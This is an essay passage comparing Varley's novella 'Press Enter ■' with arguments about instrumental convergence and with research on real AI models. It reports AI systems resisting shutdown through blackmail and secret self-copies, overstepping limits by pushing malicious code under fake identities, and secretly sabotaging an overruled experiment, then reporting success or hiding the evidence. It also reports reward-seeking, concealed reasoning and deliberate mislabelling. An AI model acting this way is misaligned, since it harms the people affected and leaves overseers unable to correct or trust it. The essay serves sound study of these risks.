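Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, had already replied to Gallow and to an earlier paper of Thorstad's. He treats power as the range of outcomes, or of odds on outcomes, that an agent can bring about. When one position clearly offers more power than another, he proves, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose it. But often neither does. Imagine four possible outcomes and two options:

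- The agent rules out any one outcome, and the other three become equally likely.
- The agent raises the chance of any one outcome to a half, and each of the others has a chance of one in six.

An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should take the first option, while one that wants only one outcome should take the second. Nobody can say which option an agent would prefer without knowing its goals. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence may predict little about machines with many rivals. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

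*The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a form of instrumental convergence, concedes to Gallow that such an argument yields "an incentive, not a prediction". That seems about right. Thorstad's doubts about the stronger conclusion are convincing, although one of his supporting examples is weak. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds, but a deceptively aligned system would have refused too.

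Tarsney's exception makes Varley's machine look odd. If it can make a policeman shoot himself by flickering a screen, and it has no rivals, it has a better chance of near-absolute power than most agents. Yet it kills to protect itself and otherwise shows little sign of seeking power.

### A company builds the machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the arguments into a story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide, the story begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model called Sable. Sable hides its abilities and gathers computing power. Later, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, it releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will need its help to cure them.

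AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes by the makers of a video version, mentions that Sable has a long-term memory and works better the more machines it runs on. The second feature is rather like Lisa's idea that the number of computers matters, though she was wondering whether more computers could create a mind, and extra machines only make Sable more capable.

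Yudkowsky and Soares have Galvanic use AI supervisors and honeypots (fake opportunities to misbehave that test whether an AI will take them). They explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, on the book's website, that they didn't want readers to think Sable won only because its makers were reckless. In Varley's novella, the bait is offered to a person. A screen invites Osborne to press Enter to know more, and he does. Galvanic also sees warning signs and carries on, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* as, in a sense, the point of no return. "Press Enter ■" has no such moment, because nobody is in charge of the machine.

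Sable has designers, while the network intelligence, if Victor's fears are right, may have none. But nobody chose the goals that lead Sable to do harm, so in that respect it is undesigned too. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe Sable's story as an example of how AI is liable to develop "weird and unintended preferences".

Critics object to how quickly Sable becomes dangerous. Asterisk's review *More Was Possible* finds that the story depends heavily on a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, and that the book does little to justify it. In the online discussion *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a critic complains that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight", though others there disagree. If the complaint is fair, the book has more in common with the old stories of waking machines than it might appear. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion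 phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow scenario from the plausible ones.

### What a story can prove

Yudkowsky warned against learning about AI from stories long before he co-wrote one. In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), he complained that whenever he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They didn't believe the films, but they still started the conversation from them. He pointed out that storytellers, unlike forecasters, have to be entertaining. They also have to pick one future and fill in the details, while a forecaster can divide the odds among many.

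Those details make a story more convincing but less likely to come true. In "Press Enter ■", a mind arises in the network, wants secrecy and can kill through a screen. If each step had a one-in-ten chance given the steps before it, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario has the same problem, and The Argument notes that they take care to explain that they aren't predicting that particular sequence of events.

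The chess robot is also fictional, but readers can work out how its best plan would change if its goal or the odds of a successful attack were different. They can't do this with the network intelligence, because Varley never says what it wants. His novella can't show that such a machine is likely, or even possible.

The story can show what the situation might look like to the people in it, which the arguments mostly leave out. Omohundro and Bostrom state the machine's goal at the start, while Lisa has to begin with a suicide note in the wrong programming style and a name missing from every file. Anyone looking for a real hidden system would also have to work from clues like these, and a story is a reasonable place to get ideas about what to look for.

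There is no evidence that Varley influenced any of these writers. Vinge is the most likely to have been influenced. His novel *The Peace War* was on the Hugo ballot in the year that "Press Enter ■" won, so he very probably knew of the novella, but it isn't among the nine works of fiction in his 1993 list of sources. For an example of a waking internet as a nightmare, he cited Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers*, which ran in *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine* less than three years after Varley's novella had appeared there. No writer on AI risk seems to have cited "Press Enter ■", so comparisons between the novella and their arguments are made in hindsight.

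## How real AI systems behave, compared with the machine in the novella

AI developers now test their systems for some of the behaviors Varley's characters feared, such as hiding their actions and harming people who get in the way. Unlike Victor and Lisa, researchers can run the same system many times and change one thing to see its effect. But most of the tests are simulations, and the systems sometimes detect this, which makes the results harder to interpret.

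### Traits that nobody intended

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build their AI systems on purpose, in data centres. They choose the training tasks and how to score them, but a system may score well in ways they did not intend.

One such reason is reward-seeking, which means aiming at whatever the training process scores highly, instead of at what users or developers want. It is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically whenever the grader, the automated process that scores their work, rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They worked roughly like this:

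1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They generated a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies a programming job in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then either keep its word or finish the job.

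A model that cared about its developers' wishes would keep the promise more often in the first world, and a reward-seeking model would keep it more often in the second. Højmark and colleagues tested this on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
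|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. But it became much more honest once it believed that honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial matters, such as whether the model used single or double quotation marks in its code. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and OpenAI's leadership, although the rise was clear in only two of the four main sets of tasks.

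*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why such traits spread. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

Like Varley's machine, reward-seeking arises without anyone wanting it or putting it there. But it comes from training, which shapes a model roughly as natural selection shaped brains, rather than from the number of connected computers. The goals also differ, since a reward-seeking model needs somebody to grade its work, while Varley's network intelligence seems to want nobody to look at it.

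### Concealment

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. It need not have planned to deceive anybody, because training had penalised it for talking about shortcuts.

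*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a more deliberate kind of concealment. The researchers placed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated research project and gave it a history of objecting to an experiment that it believed would stop another model from withdrawing consent. The project's leader had overruled it. In one run, Gemini reasoned that people would restart the experiment if it cancelled the job openly, so it secretly made a change that kept the experiment from having any effect, then reported success. When the leader asked direct questions, it confessed and wrote, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection".

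Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, though all ten sometimes interfered and told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they had refined the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test, and it was only slightly more likely to interfere secretly in those runs than in the others.

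The British government's AI Security Institute found that two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, didn't spontaneously try to sabotage safety research in its tests. The institute couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

Varley's machine could have had the same reason for secrecy as Gemini. In a simulated cybersecurity job, Gemini forged a manager's name on an approval, which is a little like the forged suicide note in the novella. But Gemini's employers knew it existed, could question it and had records of its work, while Lisa had only a program in the wrong style and nobody to question.

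Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was taking account of a grader, although neither its instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned one. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but finding nothing suspicious in it doesn't prove much.

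### People as tools

In July 2026 UK AISI set seven models a cybersecurity puzzle that required finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran the puzzle 122 times with open internet access and with the developers' filters against dangerous behaviour switched off. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places in nine of the model's 43 runs.

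In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

In the novella, Kluge used Little Billy Phipps in much the same way, but Phipps knew what the job was and was paid for it. Mythos 5 offered the maintainer nothing and lied about what the code would do.

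The best-known example of a machine hiring help is still OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. During a test, it messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get help with a puzzle meant to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight.

Kluge used other people because he needed somebody to act where he couldn't, and a simulation by Lynch and colleagues comes closer to this. Claude Opus 4.5 played an office assistant called Atlas that had found evidence of a misleading safety claim. The company's leaders told Atlas they were satisfied with the result, and the system blocked its email to outside auditors. Atlas then gave the evidence to Jenny, a nervous junior researcher, kept her informed as time ran out, and helped her word the question she posted to outside experts. It also warned her about the risk to her job and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice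 her career. An AI also played Jenny, so we can't tell from this case how easily a real employee would have agreed.

Mythos 5 may not have known that it was attacking a real person, because in its reasoning it had called the maintainer a simulated "persona". To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, returned to the moment just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work so far. They added statements that the maintainer was real and had no part in the test. This time they simulated everything after that point.

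When the researchers made about four such additions and asked Mythos 5 separately about an attack, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With sixteen additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", because the model's bad arguments all supported the conclusion that let it carry on. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human programmer who uses such assistants would also have one. The suspicion seems reasonable, but the researchers had no access to the details of the model's training, so they couldn't establish the cause.

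They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six in between 0 and 8 per cent. These figures may overstate or understate how the models would behave outside the test. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that somebody was testing their alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models were careful only because they suspected a test.

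Mythos 5's behaviour fits the definition of power-seeking, since it tried to gain far more control over systems and people than its task required. It also supports Lisa's guess that a network mind would not hate people, because Mythos 5 showed no sign of hating the maintainer and seems to have been trying only to finish the puzzle. But Lisa also guessed that such a mind would not notice people, and Mythos 5 almost certainly did, because it needed a person to approve its code.

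UK AISI found behavior close to her idea of computers passing messages. An agent had left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same puzzle, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. They were cooperating through a network, though nothing suggests that they became a single mind.

### People as threats

Lynch and other researchers published an earlier report, *Agentic Misalignment*, in 2025. In its best-known scenario, a model handled a company's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. Most of the models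 tested were willing to do so.

Critics called these scenes contrived, and they were partly right. The researchers had put the threat and the secret in the same inbox and left the model few ways to save itself other than blackmail. The blackmail rates therefore show what models could do in such a situation, but give little evidence of how often they would end up in one. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their later report, since they went looking for failures and adjusted the scenes until they found some.

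Anthropic has since reported much less blackmail in the original scenario. Part of the improvement may come from models recognising the test. When researchers suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent.

A milder version of this behavior has occurred outside of experiments. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI broad permissions. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. A single incident doesn't show how often agents behave this way.

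Lynch and colleagues wrote a simulation inspired by the case and instructed Gemini to accept a shutdown gracefully. When its operator asked it to finish up, Gemini copied its memory to a public page, reasoning, "I can't risk being deleted." When told to remove the copy, it made a secret one. Instrumental convergence predicts this sort of self-preservation, although the simulation was built to provoke it.

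The real systems and the network intelligence both act against people who get in their way. The executive could shut the model down and the maintainer could reject the agent's code, but as far as the story shows, Kluge, Lisa and Osborne had no such power over the network intelligence. They died after merely looking into it. Blackmail also requires a demand, which reveals to the victim that somebody is there. Varley's machine never asks for anything, even when Victor offers it his silence.

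Kluge, who collected his neighbours' secrets and put them in his will, is the character who most resembles the blackmailing models. No machine killed anybody in any of these incidents. The deaths in the 2025 report were fictional, and no study here involved anything like a screen that can make a policeman shoot himself.

### Telling a hidden agent from an ordinary failure

UK AISI discovered the attack by Mythos 5 because its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They then read the model's records and found the rest of the attack. Without those records, they would have needed another way to tell whether the system had an aim or was broken.

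One way to tell a deliberate wrong answer from a mistake is to change the consequences of the answer. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on moral grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the instructions said that this label would help to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74.4 per cent of calls. When the researchers reversed the consequence, it was wrong in 3.3 per cent. A model that had misread the transcript would have made about as many mistakes either way.

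Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), which Victor half suspects of having built the novella's machine. A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that officials and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. AI played an indirect part, because organisations were hurrying to repair flaws it had found, and such repairs can cause faults. The director of national intelligence blamed them for the NSA's outage.

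A cluster like this looks more suspicious than it is. If major outages happened independently, once a week on average, five or more would still fall in the same week about once every five years. The rate is invented, and some of the November failures were much rarer than that, but such coincidences are bound to happen occasionally.

Better evidence of a hidden agent would be the same unexplained login at several of the organisations, altered records, or faults that moved whenever engineers got close to them. Lisa's comparison of the suicide note with Kluge's other programs was such evidence, because code doesn't become tidier by accident. A perfectly hidden agent would leave no traces, but anyone who treats their absence as a reason for suspicion will end up worrying about things like the water pipes, as Victor does.

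### Stories about AI in training text

Language models first learn from huge amounts of text, including a good deal of writing about dangerous AI. If a model learns from that writing what an AI is supposed to be like, the writing might help cause the behaviour it warns about.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch with different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave noticeably more. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

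Højmark and colleagues considered a similar possibility when they wrote their fake documents. They described what graders and company leaders wanted but left out any accounts of AI models obeying those wishes, because a model might have just imitated such accounts.

Tice and colleagues found good evidence that what models read about AI can affect how they behave. But their models had only 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards, and the leading companies' models may respond differently. The researchers also varied the amount of a whole kind of text and used documents written for the experiment, so their results can't show what any single published story does to a model, or whether fiction has more effect than news reports or research papers about the same dangers.
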